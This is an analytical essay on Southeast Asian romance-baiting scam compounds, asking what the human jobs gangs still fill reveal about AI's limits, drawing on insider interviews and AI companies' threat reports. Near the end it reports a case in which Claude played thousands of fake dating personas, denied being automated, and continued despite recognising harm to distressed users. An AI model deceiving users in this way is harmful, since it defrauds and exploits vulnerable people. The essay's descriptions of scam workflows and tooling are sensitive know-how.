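# What the jobs that fraud gangs still give to people reveal about the limits of AI

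## Why look at fraud to learn what AI can do?

A romance-baiting scam is a fraud that builds a false friendship or romance by text message and then steers the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. It used to be called pig butchering, a name that comes from the fraudsters, who speak of fattening a "pig" before slaughter. INTERPOL (2024) asked the public to stop using the term because it shames victims and deters them from seeking help. The fraud has three stages. In the opening stage, the fraudster contacts strangers in bulk, often with a text that seems to have reached the wrong number, and drops anyone who looks poor or suspicious. In the grooming stage, the fraudster uses an invented identity to chat attentively with the victim every day for weeks, and mentions money only late and in passing. In the extraction stage, the victim pays into a fake trading site that shows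 invented gains, and the fraudster presses them harder and harder to pay in more. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders, calls the same stages hook, line and sinker, and finds that losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Much of this work happens in scam compounds, guarded sites where many workers, often trafficked, are forced to run online frauds. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites an estimate of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries, most of whom had been deceived by recruiters about the job or its conditions. Some compounds cover more than 500 acres and have their own supermarkets and casinos behind walls topped with barbed wire. In *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres*, Mishra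 (2026) reports that survivors described having their passports confiscated and being tortured for missing quotas. Compounds are the extreme case, and in *A World of Deceit*, a global survey, Amerhauser and Goodwin (2026) also found scam centres in prisons, flats and ordinary-looking call centres.

Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. He told the Associated Press, whose investigation ABC News ran as *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), that he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. He had orders to make each victim fall in love within four days, so grooming does not always take weeks. The software he used ran on American AI models.

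Those models are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can hold a conversation and follow instructions. ChatGPT and Gemini are the best-known products built on them. On its own, an LLM only responds when someone writes to it. An AI agent is an LLM connected to memory and tools so that it can act over many steps without a person directing each one. In a romance scam, an agent would have to remember on Thursday what the victim said about her sister on Monday, and message her first if she stopped replying.

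That takes long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many dependent steps while keeping track of what has happened. A slip at an early step can spoil a much later one. Researchers often summarise this ability as a time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said in February that coding agents could reliably finish some tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Agents have since gone far beyond that. The report also noted that leading systems had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows, and a long false courtship seems likely to involve many such errors.

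### The argument from the payroll

In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (April 2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that human-run scams are limited by the labour of talking people out of their money, not by the number who answer the first message, and that LLMs were "about to change that". Gangs have since adopted LLMs but still use people. By late 2025 AI was writing and sending the first messages in some scam centres, the researcher Ling Li said in Ang's *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia’s scam complexes* (2025). Li expected that it "may eventually replace even the subsequent steps". *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies global security, describes compound workers who use AI tools to augment their work. Gangs are also still recruiting people to make around a hundred live video calls a day, according to advertisements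 found by WIRED and summarised in Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026).

Some observers see in this a measurement of AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Fraud gangs seek profit, and no regulator, union or concern for reputation holds them back from replacing workers with software.
2. They can get current AI models.
3. Wherever AI can do a task, it does the task for less than a worker costs.
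4. So a task that gangs still give to people is one that AI cannot yet do.

Gangs still rely on people to groom victims and to improvise the persuasion that gets the money. According to the argument, this shows real limits of AI, which cannot yet carry a long task through or improvise against a wary person.

*How Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams*, by the consultancy BCG, contains a version of this. It describes a hypothetical new model that can plan and carry out a long sequence of actions over several days, which a syndicate uses to run romance scams from end to end. The scenario treats long-horizon agency as the missing part.

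The claim about profit and restraint is mostly right. Amerhauser and Goodwin found that compounds need high-level political protection but, once they have it, operate "with little fear of repercussion". OHCHR reported that many centres resume or relocate promptly after a raid and replace the freed workers with new recruits. Gangs do face some legal pressure, however. Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026) reports a US strike force and American pressure on Cambodia over an industry that takes an estimated $10 billion a year from Americans, and includes a photograph of a compound abandoned since January. But this pressure hardly explains why gangs still use people. Police can find a walled compound more easily than a rented server, so the threat of raids ought to push gangs towards AI.

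Gangs' access to models also looks solid. ABC News reported that specialised scam software runs chiefly on ChatGPT and Gemini, and *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier, 2026) quoted OpenAI on a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for dating personas that led on to fake investments. OpenAI's account is an example of a threat report, a publication in which an AI company or security body describes misuse that it found and stopped. A gang that rents a model can therefore lose access to it, and the model may refuse some requests in the meantime. A gang can instead use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run beyond the view of its developer. But the argument requires that gangs can get a current model that will do this job, because a model that refuses to ask for money doesn't show whether it could talk somebody into paying.

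The claim about price is the least secure, because insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour still costs less than paying for AI.

The list also leaves out the assumption that gangs notice what AI can do and reorganise soon afterwards. Without it, step 4 doesn't follow, even if all three claims about gangs are true. Gressel and colleagues conducted the interviews that covered AI from late 2024 into 2025. If gangs take a year to rebuild their operations around a new model, then the insiders' accounts are evidence about models from 2023 or 2024, and a good deal has changed since.

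### What the payroll has that a test lacks

Evidence from fraud has many gaps, but forecasters can still use it, partly because the usual evidence has problems too. Forecasts of AI progress rely heavily on tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A score can then be too high because the model found a shortcut, or too low because it behaved differently when tested. Test designers also tend to favour tasks they can mark, and there is no answer key for a task like making a lonely stranger feel understood.

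Reports from the field have a different bias. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of AI use among cybercriminals, warns that the security industry has clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Criminal sellers exaggerate too. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, the researcher Dupont suggests tracking the share of criminal products advertised as using AI, but cautions that "advertising does not mean adoption".

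A gang's spending on workers is harder to fake than a claim about what AI can do. A gang that recruits, houses, feeds and guards thousands of people to do a job evidently believes that the job needs them, or at least that they are worth the expense. It has no reason to protect an AI company's share price. Its victims do not know that they are part of a test, so they respond as people really do, and the gang can measure the results by the money it makes. The sums are also large enough to be worth attention. OHCHR cites a figure of about $64 billion a year for the industry's worldwide profits, but cautions that the industry's size is hard to estimate.

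Several reasons for employing people instead of AI in other industries also don't apply to fraud. Hospitals may still employ people to read scans because of licensing law, fear of lawsuits or patients' wishes, and builders may still employ bricklayers because software has no hands. Romance-baiting requires no licence and happens almost entirely in text, the medium LLMs handle best. In theory, at least, that leaves few reasons to use a person for it other than some shortcoming of the AI.

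### A car that parks itself

The phrase "on paper" blurs the difference between capability, reliability and adoption. For a car with a self-parking button, capability is whether the car can get itself into a tight space at all, reliability is how often it does so without scraping a wheel, and adoption is whether the owner presses the button. A neighbour who sees the car parked by hand every evening learns something about adoption but very little about capability or reliability. The button may not work, or it may fail one time in twenty and the owner may not trust it. The owner may also never have read the manual, or may have a son who parks the car for free.

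The argument from the payroll infers what AI can do from what gangs use it for. On long tasks, reliability can account for most of the difference between the two. Suppose that an agent writes an acceptable message 99 times in 100, and that any one bad message would end the relationship. Its chance of getting through 100 messages is then 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. One observer would call that agent capable of grooming and another would call it useless. (The figures are invented, and real victims forgive a good many odd messages, which would raise the odds considerably.) In The Economist's *AI agents lie, cheat and steal*, Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist, describes "invisible errors" that are plausible enough to escape notice and that compound as agents take on longer tasks. Klein co-founded a company that sells a remedy for these errors, but the calculation above doesn't depend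 on his word.

Hughes and colleagues distinguish capability from adoption in crime specifically. They argue that what experienced researchers achieve in a well-resourced laboratory is a poor guide to what criminals adopt, because economic and social pressures determine which techniques spread. Their example is Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it. Criminals have largely ignored it because older and simpler methods pay well enough, but the attack works, so their lack of interest was not evidence that it was impossible.

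It is uncertain how far this applies to scam compounds. Hughes and colleagues studied the online underground of forums and small operators, which they describe as having no research budget, and deliberately left out serious organised crime. The syndicates that Gressel and colleagues describe employ software teams and AI specialists, so they are better placed to adopt whatever works.

### The rival reading

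Fraud gangs may still give these jobs to people for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers behind *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, told Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, that "It may be that they don't yet feel forced to automate." Compounds pay their captives little or nothing, and some eventually collect a ransom for them. Gressel and colleagues add that syndicates already have a very profitable business model they understand, and may be unwilling to rebuild it or unable to do so quickly. The same paper also allows for the opposite explanation, that LLMs "may still fall short" at running the scam from end to end without detection or at building enough trust for the final stage.

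Both readings predict a large human workforce, so its existence does little to show which is right. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim, by comparing how probable the observation is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. The two readings differ over what would make the jobs disappear. If the obstacle is AI's ability, the jobs should go when models improve, even while captive labour stays cheap. If the obstacle is price or habit, they should go when raids and rescues make captives expensive to keep, even if models have not improved.

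Gangs may still use people for different reasons at different stages of the scam. Low-level workers, or operators, handle the opening and grooming chats, and many of them are captives, so cheap labour could easily explain why they are still there. It explains much less about closers, the senior scammers who take over a groomed victim for the extraction stage. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this work was too critical to automate, and the researchers judge that it demands improvisation. The gangs may have concluded that AI can't do the work, or they may equally be cautious about the one conversation in which a mistake throws away weeks of work.

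## Who does what in a scam compound?

The most detailed account of who does what in a scam compound comes from interviews that Gressel and colleagues conducted with 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 held higher positions and included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found insiders through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts in the region, and found the victims through a Chinese peer-support group. To protect interviewees, they made no recordings and took notes during and just after each interview.

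### From the first text to the last payment

Suppose that the victim is Martin, a widowed dentist in Ohio. Martin is invented, but insiders described each step of what happens to him.

Before anyone can write to a victim, the gang needs accounts to write from. A Malaysian survivor told researchers that the boss bought phone numbers and identities in bulk, and that low-level workers used them to register social media profiles. A reporter for The Star who walked through the Shunda Park compound after its workers had scattered found thousands of phones, and so many SIM cards on the floors of some buildings that they crunched underfoot (*At this office park, scamming the world was the business*, 2026).

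An operator, or in some compounds a bot, then sends Martin a greeting. If he answers, the operator has a few conversations to learn his age, job, family situation, daily schedule and experience of investing. The operator doesn't choose what to do with this information. "The team will decide if we continue with that person," the Malaysian survivor said. Gangs screen hard at this point because grooming takes so much labour, and they drop people who reply rarely or keep raising doubts. A dentist who lives alone and answers promptly is likely to pass this screening.

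Several people may be involved in the grooming stage, though Martin believes he is talking to one. One insider described an all-male team that posed as soldiers and shared a single laptop with face-swapping software, so that any of them could appear on a video call as the same man. Another described a "materials team" that supplied photographs to match whatever an operator had just told a victim, such as a beach for an imaginary holiday. Some gangs use real faces and voices instead, and CNN reports that traffickers increasingly target women for this. At O'Smach, on Cambodia's border with Thailand, scammers phoned their victims from rows of small booths lined with acoustic foam, shown in a photograph in The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026).

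Once Martin trusts his new friend, the operator has to hand him over to a closer. "My manager took over the account," one worker said of the moment when a victim agreed to invest. Martin sees the same name and picture, but the closer is now writing the messages. The closer gets him onto the fake trading site and lets him make a small profit, which he can often withdraw. Martin then pays in larger sums. When Martin tries to get his money out, the closer invents fees and account freezes to extract more, until Martin has nothing left or stops replying.

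Launderers then move the money through long chains of transactions. Amerhauser and Goodwin list couriers, money mules (people who pass stolen funds through their own accounts), cryptocurrency, gold and luxury goods among the means. They also found little friction between rival gangs except over payment channels and laundering, which suggests that gangs find it harder to secure ways to move money than to find victims.

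The operators work under an ordinary-looking hierarchy. BOOM's *Sold And Trapped* describes one compound where workers sat in teams of eight under a team leader, with a manager over several teams and a Chinese syndicate at the top. An insider at a company of about 100 people told Gressel and colleagues about a similar structure with teams of 12. The leaders there answered workers' questions, watched them, and reported those who misbehaved to a "punishment team". Senior staff also revise the scripts. The compound often belongs to someone else, who houses and feeds the workers of several such companies and secures protection from the local authorities.

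### Where the 87 per cent comes from

Gressel and colleagues worked out the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims sketched and figures that the division's human resources staff confirmed. They found that 87 per cent of its people, roughly 260, worked on the opening and grooming stages. The other 13 per cent, roughly 40, handled extraction, strategy, laundering and technical systems.

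The paper's abstract presents the figure as a fact about scam labour in general, but the figure covers only one division of one company. The researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites, and Amerhauser and Goodwin found that scam centres differ greatly in how they organise work. The pattern of many juniors and few seniors probably holds widely, since it appears in almost every account, but the exact share could easily be quite different elsewhere.

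The figure also combines two jobs, sending greetings to strangers and keeping up false relationships. The difference matters for the argument about AI because keeping up a false relationship seems to need memory and a long-term plan, which sending greetings does not. If half of the 260 people spend most of their day on accounts and first messages, far fewer than 260 are keeping up relationships. The paper doesn't give the split, and there may not be a clean one, because the same operator often does both.

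The 13 per cent includes team leaders as well as closers, because Gressel and colleagues count both as senior staff. If a division of 300 had one leader for every 12 people, as the other company did, it would have about 25 leaders, leaving around 15 senior staff for everything else. Some leaders may also act as closers. By this rough calculation, a gang would save few staff by automating extraction, even with an AI system as good as its best closer. Most of the workforce does the opening and grooming, so the fact that gangs still employ these people is evidence about AI's limits at those stages only.

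### How much of grooming is scripted

Gangs have tried to take the skill out of grooming, which involves reading a stranger's moods, inventing a life and remembering it. This weakens the argument from the payroll, which relies heavily on the idea that people are doing something subtle that software can't. Gressel and colleagues describe standard training and playbooks that let inexperienced recruits start quickly, with guidance on keeping up a persona and answering objections. "We just had to copy and paste," said a survivor from a compound in Myawaddy, Myanmar, though the training there also covered how to provide "emotional value" and something about personality types. Gangs also choose personas that require little invention. Another survivor posed as a woman with a career in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask about the details.

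Workers do this under quotas and have little time for subtlety. Koorimannil, the worker who posed as Ella, targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a single month, according to records he smuggled out, which ABC News reported from the Associated Press investigation. His targets included a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina. If he worked the 15-hour days that BOOM describes, he was reaching nearly two new people a minute. He can't have written a separate message to each of them, let alone groomed them, so almost all must have dropped out at the opening stage or soon after.

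The people who stayed did not get much of his time either. He handled 100 or more chats per 15-hour shift, which left at most nine minutes for each person, including the time to read their messages. "Everyone is a robot there," he said. He is only one worker, and he had only four days per victim, but nine minutes a day is much less attention than a victim may believe they are getting from a patient, devoted suitor.

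Survivors have a reason to play down their own skill. Some countries treat them as offenders, which is why Gressel and colleagues recommend legal immunity for people forced into fraud. Someone in that position might naturally say "I only pasted what they gave me." But the scripts do exist. When the Thai military took reporters around the O'Smach site, they could look through scam scripts, as a photograph in Wu's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (2026) shows.

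It is harder to know what happens when a conversation leaves the script. One of the five victims interviewed said they had refused several times to invest. The scammer praised the victim's caution, apologised for causing discomfort, and then suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's own account instead. The scammer may have improvised this, used the playbook's standard answer to a cautious victim, or followed the advice of a team leader, whom operators could ask when they got stuck. Grooming therefore seems to be mostly routine work with some hard moments, but the interviews don't show how often those moments come or who deals with them.

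### What insiders said about AI

Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they asked reported using ChatGPT daily. Most used it to polish the tone of drafts, to translate, and to write replies based on the chat history. To get a reply, an operator pasted the victim's messages into ChatGPT and pasted its answer back into the chat. "I do not speak a single word English," one worker said. The insiders' managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government.

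Anything closer to automation was still experimental. Fewer than 35 per cent of the 34 described such practices, which included AI-written variations on the first greeting, shared collections of prompts, and small tests in which one operator used AI to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a gang that had fully automated grooming or a whole scam, but the researchers saw automation of the opening stage and early grooming increase over the year before they wrote.

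A similar division of labour still existed in August 2026, at least judging by the tools that Eric Huber, who works on fraud intelligence at TD Bank, demonstrated at the Black Hat security conference. They "help some poor person do the scamming", in his words, and do not automate the scam, according to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026).

These accounts make the headcount harder to interpret. An operator who can't read English and pastes ChatGPT's replies into a chat counts as one human groomer, but the model has written most of what the victim reads. The operator's job may be to choose between drafts, catch occasional mistakes, and keep a hundred chats going. A gang might need people for that because the model is unreliable or because nobody there has connected it to the messaging app, and the operator's presence doesn't show which.

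### Why senior people keep the extraction stage

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that specialists handle extraction because the stakes are high and the work takes improvisation. The researchers add that these closers also manage the fake trading site, invent transactions and deal with the laundering. Whether a gang could give this job to an AI system therefore depends partly on whether the system could hold the conversation and partly on whether the gang would let it handle money.

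The timing supports the explanation about stakes. By the researchers' account, LLMs became the gangs' central writing tool in 2024, but the handover to senior staff began earlier. According to the paper's main text, all 145 insiders described the handover, while an appendix gives the number as 127. Even on the lower figure, at least 93 of the 111 insiders outside the AI interviews must have described it. Gangs were already keeping extraction away from junior operators before software was an option. That doesn't mean junior operators can't persuade anyone to pay, and gangs may be withholding the job from software out of the same caution.

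The claim that extraction is too critical to automate also rests on the accounts of fewer insiders than the total of 145 suggests. Only 34 answered the added questions about AI. Most of the full sample were low-level workers who, according to the paper, never ran the extraction stage. One had handed victims to another team as soon as the relationship felt stable, and said of what came next, "I do not know how they cheat the money." The 30 senior insiders are better placed to say what a closer does, but they also include smugglers and launderers, and the paper doesn't say how many had been closers.

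### How many people do this work?

The UN human rights office puts the number of workers at 300,000 or more. In July 2026 the International Organization for Migration, the UN's migration agency, estimated that there were up to 300,000 in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, and reported a sharp rise in trafficking into the centres, according to The Straits Times. The two figures support each other less than they seem to, because the first is a minimum and the second a maximum, and they may share an origin.

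In August 2023 the UN human rights office cited credible sources for at least 120,000 people in Myanmar, and around 100,000 in Cambodia, who might be in forced scam work. UNOG Newsroom, the UN's news service in Geneva, reported those figures with a warning that secrecy and gaps in the official response make the scale hard to estimate. *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (United States Institute of Peace, 2024) built on UN research. Commsrisk lists the institute's figures as 120,000 scammers in Cambodia, 100,000 in Myanmar and 85,000 in Laos, a total of 305,000 for the three countries, and about half a million worldwide. The Cambodia and Myanmar figures are the reverse of the UN's. The institute may have had grounds to revise both, or someone may have swapped them by accident.

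The estimates also count different people. The UN's 2023 figures covered people whom gangs may have forced to run scams, while the later ones cover everyone working in the centres. These groups could differ greatly in size. A trafficked worker called Akshit guessed that 40 per cent of the people in his compound were there willingly, for around $5,000 a month, according to BusinessWorld's *Inside Southeast Asia’s scam compounds* (2026).

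The trend in staff numbers would be more useful than the total for judging AI's effect, but the estimates are too coarse to show whether AI has replaced anyone. They have stayed near 300,000 since 2024, a period in which ChatGPT became a daily tool in the compounds. If gangs had cut their staff by a fifth, probably none of these estimates would have shown it.

Wu's report puts 10,000 workers at the O'Smach complex alone, which covers about 197 acres. Buildings are easier to count than people, and *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* explains that the Associated Press verified satellite images of 25 compounds in Myanmar that had appeared or grown significantly since a crackdown in October 2025. Whoever paid for those sites presumably expected to fill them with workers. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and it is probably the best available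 that gangs still wanted large numbers of people in 2026.

### What the witnesses could not see

Most of what outsiders know about the division of labour still comes from people who got out, whose accounts are vivid and often agree. Two of the researchers on the Gressel study separately sorted a shared set of interviews by theme and matched closely (a score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), and by the end new interviews had stopped producing new themes. Those checks show that the team read its notes consistently and had heard most of what this kind of witness could tell, but the interviews still leave out whatever the witnesses never saw. The UN human rights office also relied on survivors, drawing the details in its 2026 report mainly from 19 victims, according to Scroll's *‘Wicked problem’*.

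Survivors' accounts can be out of date, because they describe the compound as it was when they left and may not speak to a researcher until months later. Gangs also take time to adopt a new AI model, which adds to the delay. The Associated Press reduced this problem by interviewing current as well as former scammers, three dozen people in all, and it also had tens of thousands of leaked files.

The workers' rank also limits what they can report. Operators know their own desks, their scripts and their team leader. What they report about the rest of the operation is often second-hand, like the worker who had "heard from our supervisor" that AI was now writing the scripts. An operator who transfers an account to another team can't tell who picks it up. If a gang had begun to let an AI agent handle some of its smaller victims after the handover, most of the people in this sample could not have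 known.

The most serious problem is that the method can only detect operations that employ people. Gressel and colleagues looked for insiders through charities and survivor networks, and a fraud run entirely by software has no trafficked workers to interview. If AI agents already ran one romance-baiting scam in ten from start to finish, the same interviews would still have produced no report of a fully automated scam. The absence of such reports is almost equally likely whether or not these operations exist, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of how common they are.

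The interviews are much better evidence about automation inside the compounds. If a gang had replaced half of its groomers with software, the other half would probably have noticed, and some of them would have been put in charge of supervising chatbots. None of the 34 interviewees reported anything on that scale. By early 2025, compounds in Southeast Asia were probably using AI to speed up their operators and had not replaced most of them.

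Satellite images and phone data miss automated scams, as survivors' accounts do, because such scams need no dormitories for workers. Victims believe they are talking to a person whether or not the scam is automated. Traces of an automated scam would more likely appear in the records of the companies that supply the AI models, messaging accounts and payment channels.

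## Which scam tasks has AI taken over?

AI companies hold some of those records. When a scammer asks ChatGPT to translate a victim's message or draft a reply, OpenAI receives the text, and its investigators can study it once they have tied the account to fraud. Anthropic can do the same with its Claude models. Both companies have published threat reports on scams since 2025, and C4ADS has analyzed some of the software that gangs buy. Together, these sources cover more than a year and a half, long enough to show whether gangs have handed more of the work to AI.

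### Translation and borrowed phrases

OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (February 2025) described a group of accounts, apparently in Cambodia, whose users mostly wrote in Chinese. The scammers used ChatGPT to write friendly comments, often about golf, under the social media posts of men over 40, many of them in medicine. More often, they used it to translate ongoing chats. A scammer wrote a line in Chinese, ChatGPT translated it into Japanese or English, and then it translated the victim's reply into Chinese. Sometimes the scammer asked for a reply in the voice of a flirtatious young woman and supplied a biography with her name, job and hobbies, which typically mentioned that she dabbled in online investment.

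People decided what to say in this operation, and AI mostly translated it into the victim's language. In early 2025, the scammers were already using AI this way at the extraction stage, when they try to get the victim's money. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages urging victims to pay into a trading app, and excuses for why victims couldn't withdraw their profits. Some targets called the scammer a fraud or asked to be left alone, while other chats mentioned payments of thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not confirm.

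OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (June 2025) describes a task scam, in which victims earn imaginary wages for trivial jobs and then have to pay to collect them. This gang offered more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok. Most of its requests to ChatGPT were again for translation, this time between Chinese and six languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. ChatGPT also wrote a recruiting text that the gang sent to random British numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator.

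The introductory messages that followed on WhatsApp and Telegram did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. They were routine texts that would suit any victim, so a gang could paste them repeatedly without an LLM. Some of the work that gangs do without AI is therefore too simple to need it, and is not evidence of AI's limits.

By then, other people were selling AI help to scammers as a service. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a Telegram bot that had over 10,000 users a month and that its sellers marketed for romance scams. The bot passed each request to one of several AI models. The sellers recommended Claude as the "high EQ" (emotionally intelligent) model and offered others for making profile pictures. One screenshot shows a user asking for a compliment to send to a potential victim. The user still had to decide when to send it, send it and handle the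 reply.

According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), all the scam operations the company had banned that year by October used AI primarily to save effort and reach more people. Most were "fitting AI into existing scam playbooks", but a few went further. One Cambodian operation had ChatGPT invent detailed biographies for fake investment experts, then pasted in victims' messages and asked it to continue the conversation in character. The 34 insiders described the same routine to Gressel and colleagues. Another operation invited people into WhatsApp groups where half a dozen investors seemed to be chatting with an expert. The scammers controlled every account and had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block.

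### Software that removes the copying and pasting

An operator who copies text by hand between ChatGPT and a chat window loses time on every message, and specialised software removes that step. Working with the Associated Press, C4ADS interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, then studied two sets of tools the scammers used, KT Smart Translation and the 007TG suite. C4ADS collected the sellers' advertising, downloaded some of the programs and searched their code to find which AI models they used.

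KT connects to a user's accounts on 14 platforms and translates chats in real time, in more than 100 languages. It also keeps the logs and can translate them into Chinese at any time, so a supervisor who reads only Chinese can check what a worker has been telling a victim. One of its four chatbots helps users play a character. A user posing as a marine engineer, for example, can give it facts about the profession, which it stores and uses to suggest fitting replies.

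SCRM Champion, part of the 007TG suite, came closer to automation. It showed accounts from 15 platforms on one screen, with an AI assistant that wrote automated replies and suggested follow-ups. Its developers also wanted it to show whether a colleague had already contacted a target, and they advertised automatic transfers of targets between workers. Such transfers suit the handover from operator to closer, but they only move the victim's record between the two people and don't replace either of them.

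Supervisors got tools too. CloudSeven, another 007TG product, logged workers' hours, took random screenshots of their desktops and produced AI-written reports on their behaviour. C4ADS couldn't establish which AI models, if any, CloudSeven's monitoring component used. SCRM Champion tracked emotional changes in targets' replies, which C4ADS thinks may have shown managers whether a worker was making progress. Such tools don't seem to have made human overseers unnecessary, since Koorimannil's compound had men with electric batons.

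The code and the advertising show what these programs could do, but they reveal much less about how workers used them. Nobody knows how many operators let the assistant reply on its own. But scammers did buy the tools, and those buyers took in tens of millions of dollars, according to an analysis of cryptocurrency payments reported in AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026). 007TG shut down in December 2025, blaming hackers.

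The C4ADS study helps explain why gangs still use human operators. SCRM Champion's customers had a model connected to their messaging app, and job postings show that this connection was being built in 2024. If those gangs still kept a person in every chat, the lack of a connection can't have been the reason. They may have found that the automatic replies weren't good enough. Such tools can also run on old models. KT's character chatbot used GPT-4, which OpenAI first released in March 2023, so a gang disappointed with it in 2025 had learned little about the best models of that year.

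### A chatbot receptionist

In February 2026, OpenAI reported its first case of a chatbot dealing with scam victims by itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls the scheme Operation "Date Bait" and says it was very likely based in Cambodia. A fake dating agency targeted young Indonesian men, combining romance with a task scam. Some gang members typed into ChatGPT by hand, and one OpenAI customer had connected the company's models directly to the gang's software.

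A man who clicked on one of the agency's advertisements reached an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It offered him a choice of women and types of relationship, then sent him to Telegram. There the receptionist, now played partly by software and partly by people using ChatGPT, continued the conversation and invited him to join a dating platform. The platform showed him AI-written announcements about other clients who had won prizes. Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pushed him through increasingly expensive tasks, leading to a final demand for money that the gang called the "kill".

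People therefore took a larger part when more money was at stake, much as they do in the compounds. The chatbot worked alone only at the start, where it had the easy job of getting men to pick from a menu and follow a link. These men had already chosen to click on an advertisement for a dating and escort service. The gang didn't need to keep them company for weeks before asking for money, so the case shows that a chatbot can open a scam but gives little evidence about whether one can groom a victim.

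The gang also used ChatGPT internally, to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and to produce daily reports listing each victim, the staff assigned to them and the sum the gang hoped to take in the end. OpenAI considered the mixture of manual prompting and an automated chatbot unusual. In the other scam case in the same publication, which was more traditional, scammers posing as lawyers offered to recover money for people who had already been defrauded, and used ChatGPT most often to translate.

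OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a gang probably based in or near Poipet, a Cambodian border city. The gang ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also impersonated the police. It used ChatGPT to maintain fake personas, write and translate messages, and forge passports, legal notices and a cryptocurrency trading screen. Gangs were already using ChatGPT for all of this in 2025, except for some of the forgeries.

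This gang also used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements for staff. They offered work as a "chatter", with air travel, food, housing and immigration papers provided. Other users kept records of workers' debts, fines and loan repayments, and some conversations referred to escape attempts. The gang clearly knew how to use an LLM but was still recruiting people to chat. This is about as direct as evidence from a threat report gets that a gang in 2026 thought human chatters were worth having, though it doesn't show why.

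### 4,700 imaginary daters

The most automated case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An app studio in China had built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as having only human users. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 personas on these apps. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 users, most of whom did not know that software ran three out of four of the profiles they saw.

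The operation made its money from the chat itself. Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches, and bought more with coins in the app. The operation instructed Claude to take each user through a fixed sequence of conversational stages, never admit to being automated, and deflect requests for photos or video calls. Other parts of the system generated fake likes and visitors, played recorded "video" when no real person was free, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

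The studio hired real people for what Claude could not do, mainly live video calls and following users back on social media. These workers also did some chatting, by tapping one of three replies suggested by a smaller AI model from another company. If they tapped nothing, Claude could answer instead. AI ran the conversations on these apps and people stepped in to make them believable, whereas in a scam compound a person runs the conversation and asks AI for lines.

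This is a large step, but it happened outside the kind of fraud that compounds run. Users who enjoyed the conversation were already paying for it, so the studio didn't need a closer to persuade them to move their savings to a fake exchange. The relationships may also have been shallow. The average was at most about 94 messages per user over the fortnight, or fewer than seven a day, and one user's messages may have come from several personas.

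The case also bears on whether gangs can find a model that will comply. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, it recognised the harm in its written reasoning, including harm to users who had disclosed serious illness or distress, but continued. Anthropic explains that the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service and that neither the deception nor the charges could be seen from a single conversation. A model that had to talk somebody into a fake investment would see much clearer evidence of fraud, so it might well refuse more often.

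### Task by task

In the table below, "automated" means that AI does the task without a person approving each message, and "shared" means that AI does part of the task or handles only some victims. The dates are publication dates.

| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Automated, though a person often pasted in the text (OpenAI, February) | Automated inside the messaging software (C4ADS, February) |
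| Opening messages | Shared: AI wrote some texts and people sent them (OpenAI, June) | Shared, and automated at one fake dating agency (OpenAI, February) |
| Reply drafting | Shared (Anthropic, August; OpenAI, October) | Shared in Cambodia (OpenAI, July); automated for most profiles on the dating apps (Anthropic, September) |
| Grooming | People, with AI translating and drafting (OpenAI, February) | Shared at the dating agency (OpenAI, February); largely automated on the dating apps (Anthropic, September) |
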